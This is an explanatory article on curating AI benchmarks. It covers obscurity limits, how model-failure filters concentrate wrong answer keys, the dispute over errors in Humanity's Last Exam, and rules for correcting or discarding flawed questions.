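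The rare questions also showed when it helps a model to look things up. A small model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on questions about the 4,000 least popular subjects when it was given a relevant Wikipedia passage.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI released with *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), consists of 4,326 short factual questions meant to be hard for the best models of the time. Many concern very obscure facts. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues cut the set to 1,000 questions but kept the emphasis on niche knowledge. They objected instead to repetition, such as the original's 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably written because the question writers had found an easy formula.

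Haas and colleagues allowed only one question per source page so that no one writer's habits would dominate, which left 3,095 questions. They then removed close variants, which left 2,664. One of the remaining questions is about the Colombian municipality of Tipacoque. A benchmark of rare facts can include one such question, but 119 would make part of it a test of Colombian local history.

Haas and colleagues removed another 809 questions because the websites supporting the answers restricted how AI developers could use their content. They point out that the information behind a niche question may exist on very few websites. If a developer respects those sites' restrictions, its model may never have had a chance to learn the fact. The FACTS builders dealt with this by requiring every answer to be in Wikipedia, which most developers probably include in their training data.

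For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that few people know but that are useful at work. An automated system wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources, covering 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field would know the answers. One is about the heating value of coal coke in a particular unit, which most people will never need but an energy engineer might.

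The system discarded a question that asked for the exact date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The date is no more obscure than the coke figure, but it is a detail about a document rather than about programming. Jackson and colleagues tested the difficulty of their questions on language models, which can't show that experts would know the answers. A set of questions chosen for difficulty alone may fill up with the kind of trick trivia that critics have found in Humanity's Last Exam.

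Questions about rare facts also help test whether a model declines to answer rather than giving a wrong answer. AA-Omniscience adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100. In November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36%. But GPT-5 answered about 49% wrongly and scored about −10, while Claude answered about 31% wrongly and scored 4.8. This difference would hardly have appeared if the questions had been easy enough for both models to answer nearly all of them correctly.

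MSQA is meant to serve two purposes with one set of questions. Its hard tier covers less visible knowledge, and Chen and colleagues describe this tier as a stress test that does not reflect how important or common the facts are. One Russian question, which most Russians probably couldn't answer, is where and when the first congress of doctors employed by the local councils of Tver province opened (in Tver, on June 7, 1871).

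A model that gets the Tver question wrong may still understand Russian culture as well as an educated Russian does. In one analysis, eight models averaged 54.7 on the easy and medium questions and 38.9 on the hard ones. The easy and medium score is the better measure of whether a model has a country's common knowledge, because a combined score would include the obscure questions.

### Writing a limit that reviewers can apply

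Whether to set a limit, and whose knowledge it should refer to, follows from what the benchmark is for.

| What the benchmark should measure | Is an obscurity limit justified? | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge within a country | Yes | Adults who grew up there |
| Professional knowledge | Yes, but only within the profession | People who do the work |
| A skill such as clarification or logic | Yes, because an unfamiliar subject adds another way to fail | People likely to ask such questions |
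| Memory of little-mentioned subjects, or willingness to admit ignorance | No, but each answer needs a reliable source and no topic should dominate | Nobody's in particular |
| Ability to look up answers | No, provided that the documents contain the answer | Nobody's in particular |

Reviewers need a more specific instruction than "too obscure", because one may consider what their friends know and another what the whole country knows. A rule for a benchmark of Czech common knowledge could read: "Reject the question if fewer than one in ten adults who grew up in Czechia could answer it without looking it up. Judge how well known the fact is, not how famous its subject is. If you are unsure, mark the question for a second opinion." A team could also defend a threshold of one in five or one in twenty, but it should be high enough to test with a survey of manageable size.

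Reviewers will still be guessing percentages, which people do badly. The team could help them by asking 100 adults to answer 20 questions that range from very familiar to very obscure, which requires only 2,000 answers. Suppose 11 of the 100 can name the oldest line of the Prague metro. Reviewers can then judge whether a new fact is better or less well known than that one, which is easier than estimating a percentage without a comparison.

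Before the main review, two reviewers should separately apply the rule to the same 50 or so candidate questions and compare their decisions. If one rejects a question about the mayor of Kopřivnice and the other keeps it because the whole town knows the answer, the rule needs to specify that familiarity is judged across the whole country.

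## Using model failure to select difficult questions

Many curators use a model-failure filter, which keeps a question only if chosen language models answer it wrongly. They do this because testing a question on a few models takes seconds, while finding out how many people know a fact is slow and reviewers often disagree about it. The filter ensures that a new benchmark is hard for those models. But a model can fail a question because it is difficult or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter doesn't separate the two cases.

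### Why curators want harder items

Many older benchmarks have become too easy for language models. The leading models score more than 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that used to be hard for models. A question that every model answers correctly adds the same point to every score, so it doesn't help rank them.

Suppose 20 models answer an item and a share p of them get it right. The item separates each model that got it right from each that got it wrong, which makes 20p × 20(1 − p) pairs. An item's power to separate models is therefore proportional to p(1 − p).

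| Models correct, out of 20 | p | p(1 − p) | Pairs separated, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 19 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 64 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An item that every model answers correctly doesn't help rank today's models, which is a good reason to drop very easy items. The same reason applies to items so hard that no model can answer them. Curators who keep only those hard items are assuming that later models will answer some of them.

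Selecting questions that models failed produced a difficult benchmark in the case of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 public questions that the Center for AI Safety, a research group, and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the latest paper on HLE by the two organisations and their contributors, reports scores of 2.7% for GPT-4o and 8.0% for o1, two of the OpenAI models used to filter the questions. GPT-5, which came out after HLE, scored 25.3%. Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

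Questions chosen because models fail them don't stay difficult. By October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed the original HLE as a legacy test. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its main index used HLE-Diamond, a version with 500 questions on reasoning and 500 on knowledge.

The product p(1 − p) also does not depend on which models got the item right. If an answer key contains a common mistake and half the models repeat it, the item reaches the maximum of 0.25, although the models that made the mistake are marked correct and the others wrong.

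### How strict the filter is

For questions with a short written answer, which make up about three quarters of the set, HLE applied the strictest version, which required every model on the panel to fail. The panel had six models for text questions and four for questions with images, so the test was harder for text questions to pass.

For multiple-choice questions, HLE allowed one model to be right, because a model can guess correctly. If six models each guess at random among five options, there is a 74% chance that at least one picks the correct answer. Requiring all six to fail would therefore discard most questions that no model could answer except by guessing.

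MultiNRC, a 2025 benchmark from Scale AI, has more than 1,000 reasoning questions that native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese. Its builders kept a question if at least three of five leading models failed it. The benchmark can therefore include questions that one or two of the models answer correctly, and these separate current models well. If p is the share of models that answer a question correctly, the variance in their scores is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 when two of five are correct, close to the maximum of 0.25.

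Humanity's First Exam, a test of simple tasks that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, uses a much milder filter. Its builders ran each draft question four times on each of five models and kept only those that produced at least one error in the 20 attempts.

The table shows how often a sound question would pass each rule if the models' errors were independent of each other.

| Chance that each model answers correctly | All five fail | At least three of five fail | At least one error in 20 attempts |
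|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 0.03% | 6% | 99% |
| 95% | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 64% |

Real models are trained on much the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so more questions would pass the all-fail rule than the table suggests. The differences between the rules are still large. Readers learn little from a team's statement that it "filtered for difficulty" unless the team also reports the rule, the models and the number of attempts.

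Curators can also remove easy items from an existing benchmark. In 2024 Vipul Gupta and colleagues proposed SMART filtering, which drops items that strong models all answer correctly and confidently, along with near-duplicates and items the models have probably seen in training. It cut three multiple-choice benchmarks by 48% on average. Model rankings on the remaining items agreed better with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models.

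SMART filtering is less risky than selecting only questions that every model fails, because it keeps questions on which the models disagree. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys were wrong and the filter removed 48% of the questions, all with correct keys, the share with wrong keys would rise to 9.6%. Requiring every model to fail can raise that share much further.

### How Humanity's Last Exam collected its questions

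The organisers wanted questions at the limit of expert knowledge, and nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed. Each contributor entered a question, an answer and an explanation on a website, which tested the question on the panel of models. The website logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly, and these went to human reviewers. The reviewers and organisers narrowed them to 6,000 candidates, which they divided into the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The organisers use the private set to check whether developers have trained on the public one.

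Fewer than one attempt in five succeeded, but a contributor could change a question and try again, so this isn't the share of questions that passed. The guidelines encouraged revising a question, for example by changing the number of answer choices, when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

Repeated attempts let some questions through by luck. If each version of a question has a 15% chance of beating the panel, a contributor who tries five versions has a 56% chance of getting at least one through. Models' answers also vary from one run to the next. The organisers say this is why the models on the panel scored above zero on the finished set, and they chose to keep the questions those models answered correctly.

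The prizes totaled $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the top 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors received nothing for a question that the models answered correctly, however good the question was.

The guidelines asked for precise, original questions that a web search wouldn't answer. Most questions were supposed to require graduate-level expertise or knowledge of very specific topics, including "trivia" and "local customs". One published question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. A model could get either question wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it reasons poorly, and the filter doesn't separate these causes.

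*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) prints the reviewers' instructions in full. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in their fields, who scored it from 0 (discard) to 5 (top-notch). The instructions estimate three to five minutes per review and tell reviewers to check that the answer makes sense as a possible response. Reviewers didn't have to confirm the answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes. In a second round, organisers and the most thorough reviewers picked the best questions.

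At those speeds, the first round would have taken 650 to 3,250 hours for 13,000 questions. Spending an hour on each would have taken 13,000 hours, even with one reviewer per question. Checking only the final 2,500 questions thoroughly could have saved most of that time.

### Failures that have nothing to do with difficulty

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that questions which merely stump models "are not necessarily high quality". Their instructions describe several ways in which an easy question could pass:

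- Badly formatted formulas confused the models, which often answered correctly once someone fixed them. Converting an image to text often had the same effect.
- The automatic grader sometimes marked a correct answer wrong, so reviewers had to look at what the model had written.
- Some questions needed a large calculation or a computer program, and the models had no access to a calculator or other tools.

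Reviewers can spot all of these without knowing the subject well. A wrong answer key is harder to notice, particularly when the question looks difficult and the contributor has written a confident explanation. Reviewers may even find the models' failure reassuring, because they expect models to get such a question wrong.

The organisers later looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search tool but not without one, read these by hand, and removed those that a simple web search would answer. This suits the aim of testing what models know. But the search had confirmed the answer keys for these questions, so removing them slightly raises the share of wrong keys among the rest.

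### How the filter concentrates wrong answer keys

A small number of wrong answer keys among the submissions can become a large share of the questions that pass. Suppose contributors submit 20,000 questions and 5% of them, or 1,000, have a wrong key. A model can match a wrong key only by making the same mistake or by luck, so the models miss 95% of these, or 950. They also miss 15% of the other 19,000, or 2,850. Questions with wrong keys then make up 25% of the 3,800 that pass.

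The filter passes 19% of all submissions: 950 faulty items and 2,850 sound ones. A quarter of the items that pass are therefore faulty. If reviewers then catch half of the faulty items and discard no sound ones, 475 of the remaining 3,325 items (14%) are faulty.

In symbols, let e be the share of submissions with a wrong key, a the share of these on which the models miss the key, and b the share of sound items that the models miss. The faulty share after the filter is

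ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

The ratio of a to b determines how much the filter concentrates the errors. Here it is 95 to 15, so a faulty item is more than six times as likely to pass as a sound one. The filter reduces the number of sound items for each faulty one from 19 to three.

Better models make this worse because they miss fewer sound items. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only b.

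| Sound items that the models miss | Submissions that pass | Faulty share of those that pass | Faulty share after reviewers catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 9% | 5% |
| 15% | 19% | 25% | 14% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 83% | 71% |

A team that updates its panel with stronger models should therefore expect a larger share of wrong answer keys unless its contributors write harder questions. But harder questions may not solve the problem, because experts make more mistakes on them and reviewers have more trouble detecting those mistakes.

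The figures are assumptions, and nobody knows how many of HLE's submissions had wrong answer keys. It is more certain that the filter raises the share of faulty questions, as long as models miss the key on faulty questions more often than on sound ones.

Unclear questions also pass the filter more easily, because some models will choose a reading that doesn't match the answer key. This matters less than a wrong key under an all-fail rule, because a single model that chooses the intended reading can answer correctly and get the question rejected.

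### The dispute over HLE's chemistry and biology answers

In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for searching scientific papers, reported that published research contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse audited 321 questions using its own literature-search agent and independent experts (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Around half of the answers had support in the literature, and around a fifth depended on how someone interpreted the question or the evidence.

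One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key said oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it. FutureHouse objected that the atoms lasted for milliseconds, that oganesson is probably a solid, and that published studies of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that answered radon, which occurs naturally, would have been marked wrong, and that would have helped the question get into the benchmark.

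FutureHouse blamed the wrong answers on HLE's requirement that contributors find questions models got wrong, which encouraged trick questions, and on a review process that gave reviewers little time to notice a bad answer. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* also mentions the short reviews and the lack of a full accuracy check. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its own checks.

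The organisers replied with lower estimates. They prefer the term "expert disagreement rate" to "error rate".

| Who made the estimate | Questions | What counted against a question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one reviewer disagrees | 25% |
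| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Disagreement remains after several reviewers and the author's reply | 18% |
| HLE's organisers | Sample of the whole public set | Disagreement remains after discussion | 15.4% |

Most of the gap between 29% and 18% seems to come from the rule for counting disagreement. When the organisers counted every question with one dissenting reviewer, which they say is roughly what FutureHouse did, their figure rose from 18% to 25%, just below the bottom of FutureHouse's range.

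Using several reviewers is better in principle than using one. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports cases in which one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. A reply from the question's writer can also clear up a misunderstanding, but it isn't independent evidence, because the writer may have won a prize for the question and is probably a co-author of the benchmark paper.

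The organisers also argue that some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which outside reviewers often can't check against the literature. Such an answer could be right even if every published paper disagrees with it. This defence conflicts with HLE's requirement that answers be "easily verifiable", and users of the benchmark have no way to tell an unpublished discovery from a mistake.

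They have a stronger point about the multiple-choice questions that ask for the most plausible option offered. A reviewer who looks for a perfect answer in the literature may reject the best available option. But only 24% of HLE's questions are multiple-choice, so this can't explain most of the disagreement unless the share is much higher in chemistry and biology.

The 15.4% estimate comes from the second of two audits, in which students from top American universities solved a sample of questions in full. The 2026 paper gives the sample size as 200, while the earlier preprint gives 300. With either number, sampling error alone is four or five percentage points each way. The organisers had also removed or revised questions after the first audit, so the rate was probably higher among the submissions that passed the filter.

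Even 15.4%, or about 385 of the 2,500 public questions, is high for a benchmark on which models now get many questions right. Gemini 3 missed 51.6% of the set. If it missed every disputed question, they would account for about 30% of its apparent mistakes. The organisers have invited the public to report errors and announced an updated version, HLE-Rolling. A separate project, HLE-Verified, has rechecked and revised the original questions.

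### Reading scores on a filtered benchmark

A low score on a filtered benchmark is partly a result of the filter, which removes questions that models answer correctly. The organisers acknowledge this, but they also take the low scores as a sign of a marked gap between models and human experts. The scores alone can't establish how wide that gap is. Even if the panel of models had correctly answered half of all the expert-level questions submitted, scores on the finished benchmark would be much the same, because the filter would have removed those questions.

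The filter also puts the models on the panel at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with 400 of them in common. If curators keep only the 500 questions that A missed, A scores 0% on the finished benchmark and B scores 20%, although they scored the same on the full set.

This may have affected some of HLE's early results. On the text questions, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 13.4%. OpenAI made both models, but only o1 was on the panel. Some of o3-mini's lead may be due to better reasoning, since it did particularly well in mathematics, and some may be due to the removal of questions that o1 had answered correctly.

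Curators can reduce the problem by leaving the panel models out of the ranking or flagging their scores. They could also keep a random sample of the questions that the panel answered correctly, to measure how all the models do on ordinary expert questions. Even a sample of 200 questions would keep the margin of error to at most about seven percentage points.

It is safer to use model failure as a reason to check an item than as a reason to accept it. For CARTE, for example, people re-reviewed the items that most models missed. Models agreeing on the same "wrong" answer is a particularly useful warning that the answer key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a case in which it usually was.

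A team that still wants a failure filter could require an expert to answer each surviving question without seeing the answer key. If the expert's answer matches the key, the question is probably sound and hard for models. If it matches the models' answer, the team needs to check the key before accepting the question.

### Keeping easy questions to measure reliability

Removing easy questions makes sense for finding the limit of what models can do, but less so for finding out whether people can rely on them. A model that answers a simple question correctly 97 times out of 100 can do the task, but may still be unsuitable for work in which nobody checks each answer.

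In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this kind of reliability. Their benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of one task. A prompt may ask how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter is in each word of a neon sign. Most people could answer either by looking carefully.

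The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, which is the usual measure. A stricter measure counts a family of prompts only if the model answers all four versions correctly on every attempt. On this measure, the same models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They solved every family when they needed only one success in four attempts.

If the stricter measure requires four correct attempts at each of four prompts, a model with an independent 97% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would pass only 61% of families. The best models passed far more, so their errors must have clustered in certain families. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) mentions misjudged positions and directions (31% of the errors)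 and miscounted objects (23%).

The results also qualify the argument for dropping easy items. Across 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scores for succeeding at least once ranged only from 98.5% to 100%. On the same prompts, scores for succeeding every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. An item that barely separates models under one scoring rule can therefore be very informative under another.

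Each family of questions in Humanity's First Exam grew from a draft question on which at least one of five models had made an error. The builders also chose questions for their "Shock Value", meaning that a failure would look absurd. Because the questions are not a random sample of easy ones, the models are probably more reliable on everyday questions than these scores suggest. To estimate reliability in ordinary use, a team would need simple questions chosen without regard to whether models fail them.

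Questions with wrong keys can pass this filter too. Suppose 1% of the draft questions had a wrong key. Nearly all of these would pass, because a question is rejected only if all 20 attempts match its key. But by the earlier calculation, 64% of sound questions would also pass, even if each model had a 95% chance of answering correctly. The share with wrong keys would therefore rise only to about 1.6%.

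Google DeepMind is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong, with $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise as prizes. As with HLE, contributors have a reason to look for failures, but these answers are quicker to check. Several people can count the coffee mugs in a picture in under a minute, while a specialist may need hours to confirm an answer about hummingbird anatomy.

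## Finding and repairing factual errors and unclear wording

Reviewers can easily approve a faulty question if they read it together with its answer key. The key shows what the writer meant, so vague wording looks clear, and a plausible answer gives reviewers little reason to think of another. It is safer for them to answer the question before looking at the key.

### How to check one question

The check has five steps:

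1. Read the question without the page it came from. Look for missing details and for anything the question wrongly takes for granted.
2. Write down an answer before looking at the key.
3. Look for a second answer that a well-informed person could defend.
4. Decide whether the answer could change with time.
5. Compare the key with your own answer, and check it against evidence that the writer did not use.

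Reading the question alone exposes false assumptions and wording that makes sense only next to the source, such as "the person in this article". *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) criticises a question from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in different cultures, that asks for the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria. People there don't celebrate Thanksgiving, so no dish can be the right answer. A reviewer who started from the answer key might check only whether people in the region eat the dish it lists.

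A reviewer should answer each question before seeing the answer key, as an arithmetic problem in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) shows. Someone has 14 bags with the same number of cookies in each, and 28 cookies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are, and the key is 2. The correct answer to the question as written is 14, but a reviewer who sees the key first may divide 28 by 14, get 2 and approve the key.

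Looking for a second answer takes some effort because people tend to settle on the first reading that occurs to them. One method is to check what the writer means by each noun in the question. "Which metro line is the oldest?" is unclear because "metro" could refer to the one in Prague or the one in Kyiv.

Reviewers should check an answer key against a source other than the one the question writer used. If the writer took a wrong date from a Wikipedia page, a reviewer who opens the same page will confirm the mistake. In mathematics, a reviewer can test a formula on small cases. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recheck of all 2,500 public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, describes a key that failed this test because its general formula in n gave wrong values for small n.

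### Two rounds of checking in MultiLoKo

For *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025), native speakers from one annotation provider wrote the questions, and native speakers from another reviewed them. The reviewers checked that each question was locally relevant, clear, objective, in the right language and understandable without the source article, and that its answer was short and unlikely to change soon.

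They also checked that the key listed every acceptable version of the answer, such as "Dick Schoof" and "Prime Minister Dick Schoof". This check matters more for MultiLoKo than for many benchmarks because a program marks an answer correct only if it matches a listed one word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If an acceptable version is missing, the program marks a correct answer wrong, as it would if the key itself were wrong.

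Two more people then answered each question using the passage the writer had taken it from. They saw the answer key and the writer's explanation only after answering. They could add an equivalent answer, such as "four" for "4". The team dropped the question if either person thought the key was wrong or had given a different answer because the question was ambiguous.

The passage is the weak point because the writer and both answerers rely on the same evidence. It is a practical way to let people answer questions about little-known facts, but if the Wikipedia article is wrong, all three will probably agree on the wrong answer. The passage can also hide an ambiguity, since someone who has just read about the Prague metro is unlikely to think of Kyiv. A team could reduce both problems by giving the passage to only one answerer and asking the other to find the answer independently.

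### Repairing a question whose answer changes

MultiLoKo's guidelines for writers include a bad and a better version of a question about Sifan Hassan, a Dutch distance runner. The better version still has a fault that another edit can fix.

| Version | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| How many medals has Sifan Hassan won? | The answer rises whenever Hassan wins another medal |
| How many medals has Sifan Hassan won between 2018 and 2022 (including)? | The question doesn't specify which competitions count |
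| How many medals did Sifan Hassan win at the Tokyo Olympics, held in 2021? Key: 3, or "three" | None that a reviewer is likely to find |

Even if everyone understood the first version to mean Olympic medals, the answer key would have gone out of date. Hassan had three until August 2024 and six after the Paris Games, so a model that correctly answered six would have been marked wrong.

Adding the years keeps the answer from changing over time, but the question is still ambiguous. For 2018 to 2022, the answer is three if only the Olympics count, five if the outdoor world championships count too, and higher still if indoor and European events are included. A reviewer who looks only for answers that change over time would approve the version with the years.

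The third version still roughly tests knowledge of Hassan's medals, as the writer intended. Asking which country Hassan runs for would also give a stable answer, but it would be a different and much easier question. Officials occasionally reassign medals years later because of doping, so the curator should also record when someone last checked the answer key.

### Lists of faults

Reviewers who only mark a question "bad" leave the next person to work out what is wrong with it. A list of fault types saves that work. Tabassum and colleagues gave the annotators of URDUMMLU's examination questions five flags:

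- Two or more options are correct.
- None of the options is correct.
- The question is ambiguous, vague or lacks necessary information.
- The question refers to a picture or diagram that is missing.
- The question is out of scope.

The first two apply only to multiple-choice questions. The missing pictures are a natural result of extracting text from scanned exam papers. HLE needed a different list because most of its questions have written answers and its contributors also supplied solutions. Zhai and colleagues sort the faults into 19 types.

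| Part of the item | Types | Faults |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5 | Ambiguous or contradictory wording; false facts; missing information; conflict with accepted theory; notation that changes the meaning |
| Answer | 4 | Wrong; incomplete; too vague to verify; faulty notation or units |
| Solution | 10 | Unnecessary steps; circular reasoning; conflict with known facts; steps that contradict each other; rules used where they don't apply; unjustified certainty; missing assumptions; plausible reasoning with a hidden flaw; valid methods that give different results; faulty notation |

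The type of fault helps a team decide who should repair it. Among the computer science questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, 94.6% of the faults in the questions themselves were in notation or terminology, and a careful editor with some knowledge of the field could fix many of these. In biology and medicine, 97.2% of the faults in answers were wrong answers, which a specialist needs to correct.

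Faults in a contributor's solution usually do not affect a model's score, because scoring uses only the question and the answer key. They are still a reason to recheck the key, since a contributor who reasoned badly may have reached the wrong answer. But the list of faults includes unnecessary steps in solutions as well as wrong keys, so the total is a poor measure of how unreliable the scores are.

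Some fault types overlap. A reviewer could reasonably call the second medal question either ambiguous or missing information. Two teams that want to compare fault counts should first classify the same sample of questions.

### Whether to correct or discard

Curators have to weigh losing a question against the risk of repairing it incorrectly. Four teams balanced these differently.

| Benchmark | What the team corrected | What it did with other faults |
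|---|---|---|
| MultiLoKo | Small faults, such as a missing date or a missing version of the answer | Replaced or dropped the question |
| URDUMMLU | Typing and scanning errors, and wrong subject labels | Dropped the question |
| Vendrow and colleagues' "platinum" benchmarks | Wrong keys | Dropped badly written questions |
| HLE-Verified | Any fault that experts could repair without changing the question's aim | Kept the question but labelled it uncertain |

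MultiLoKo's reviewers made small corrections on the spot and described each one. The team ordered about 10% more questions than it needed, so it could drop some and still have 500 per language. CUS-QA's curators corrected 8% of their items, and they also fixed mostly small errors.

URDUMMLU's rules were stricter. Annotators could restore a missing letter or delete a repeated word, but they could not change a question's meaning or turn a wrong option into a correct one. Suppose a question asks which statement about Pakistan is true, and one wrong option places Lahore in Sindh. An annotator might naturally change "Sindh" to "Punjab", but that would give the question a second correct answer.

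The rules also excluded some questions that a person could have repaired. In one physics question, scanning had turned superscripts into ordinary digits, leaving no correct option. Someone with the original exam paper could have restored the superscripts, but the annotator flagged the question, which removed it.

The exam questions collected for URDUMMLU came without answer keys, so the answer that both annotators chose became the key. The team discarded 1,611 questions on which the annotators disagreed, or 10% of the 16,070 that both had answered without a flag or an "unsure". Many of the discarded questions may have been sound, because if each annotator answers 95% of sound questions correctly and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 10% of them. URDUMMLU could do without these questions because it started with 26,511 and had set aside 8,946 of them to balance the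 subjects.

Its rule for conflicting edits is harder to defend. When two annotators edited the same text differently, the team kept the longer version. If one annotator deletes a repeated word and the other only adds a missing letter, the longer version still contains the repetition. A third person should choose between the edits or combine them.

Vendrow and colleagues cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks to make sets on which a perfect score is possible. In the 14 that don't use images, they discarded 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answer keys for only 26. They explain that many badly written questions have no simple fix. For example, one asks about a curve but leaves out the equations that define it, so repairing it would mean inventing a new question.

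Others look repairable. In one problem, ten stalls hold 20 cows each, and a farmer then divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight of the stalls. The answer is 192 with ten stalls and 176 with twenty. If the answer key has one of these numbers, it shows which figure the writer intended, and changing one word would fix the question. Dropping the question is still reasonable when there are thousands more like it.

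Correcting a key can also be the wrong repair. Vendrow and colleagues keep questions with wrong keys and relabel them, so the key to the cookie problem becomes 14. That is correct, but 14 already appears in the problem. The original key of 2 suggests that the writer meant to ask how many cookies are in each bag. Rewording the question to ask that would restore the division exercise without changing the key.

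HLE's questions are much harder to replace, so Zhai and colleagues put more work into repairing them. Two outside teams of experts each proposed a repair, correcting the question first, then the solution, then the answer. Language models generated further candidate repairs. Experts inside the project then chose one version or combined several, changing as little as possible. They rejected any repair that substantially changed what the question was meant to test.

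It is sometimes hard to tell whether a repair meets that condition. One HLE question concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. It asks what fraction of the draft's words the target should accept if the two are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because graphics chips can carry out the two models' calculations slightly differently. The repaired key, "exactly 1", follows from the formula for the acceptance rate.

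The new key is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test on real chips could defend the old one. Zhai and colleagues recorded faults in the solution and the answer but none in the question. Adding "ignoring rounding errors" to the question would have ruled out the old key.

A team can also leave a disputed question unchanged and mark it. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark based on ten people's conversations with a companion chatbot, did this with 17 items after a late audit challenged their evidence or reference replies. Its published results still apply to the released set, and users can see which items to treat with caution. This works for a few disputes, but if hundreds of questions were marked, users would have to do most of the checking themselves.

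These rules cover the common cases:

| Fault | Correct it if | Discard it if |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, scanning or notation error | The source or the context shows what the writer meant | Several readings are possible and the source is missing |
| Missing date, place or unit | Adding it leaves one answer and the same aim | The addition would make the question trivial or change what it tests |
| Wrong key | Independent evidence supports a single answer | Good sources disagree |
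| False assumption or contradiction | One detail is clearly the mistake | The repair would amount to a new question |
| Two correct options | A reviewer can replace one with an option that is clearly wrong | The options overlap in several ways |

When good questions are plentiful, a team should discard borderline ones. It should be more reluctant if most of the discards would come from one subject or region, because the benchmark would then cover that subject or region less well.

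### What the recheck of Humanity's Last Exam found

Before repairing any questions, Zhai and colleagues looked for those that were sound as released. Outside experts judged each question, answer and solution, and several models tried to answer the question, with eight attempts allowed. Experts inside the project then passed a question only if there was positive evidence that it and its answer key were right, not merely because nobody had found a fault.

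Of the 2,500 questions, 668 passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. A question could be uncertain because experts disagreed, because it depended on unusual assumptions, or because the team lacked the knowledge or sources to settle it. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could check the results reliably. A sound humanities question could therefore end up uncertain because of who was available to check it. The team labelled each uncertain question with the reason and the expertise needed to resolve it.

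With so many uncertain questions, HLE has no single error rate. The result depends heavily on how someone counts them.

| Treatment of the 689 uncertain questions | Calculation | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as sound | 1,143 of 2,500 | 46% |
| Leave them out | 1,143 of 1,811 | 63% |
| Count them all as faulty | 1,832 of 2,500 | 73% |

All three figures are much higher than the HLE organisers' estimate of 15.4% for the whole set and FutureHouse's estimate of 29% for chemistry and biology. This is partly because the repaired group includes questions in which only the solution was faulty.

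Judging by the models' scores, about a quarter of the text-only questions seem to have had a repair that could affect a result, meaning a change to the question or answer, including changes to notation. GPT-5.2's score rose by 9.95 percentage points on the text-only questions overall and by 38.04 points on the changed ones. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones made up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

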